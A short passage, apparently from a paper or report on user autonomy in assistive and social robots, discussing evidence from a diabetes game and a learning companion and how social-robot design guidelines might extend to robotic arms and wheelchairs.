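The diabetes game combined several features, so its results don't show which of them helped. Results from the learning companion suggest that adding options is not enough, perhaps because the options did not matter to its users. For example, being able to choose a robot's voice does little for someone whose robot brings the wrong drink.

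Janssen and Schadenberg wrote their guidelines for social robots, and most concern what a robot says and which options it offers. The guidelines don't cover how far a joystick must move an arm or how close a wheelchair may come to a table. Designers of those machines could still use the underlying idea by letting each person choose which parts of a task to control. They would then have to test the result with people who depend on the robot, including those who need more than ten seconds to say no.
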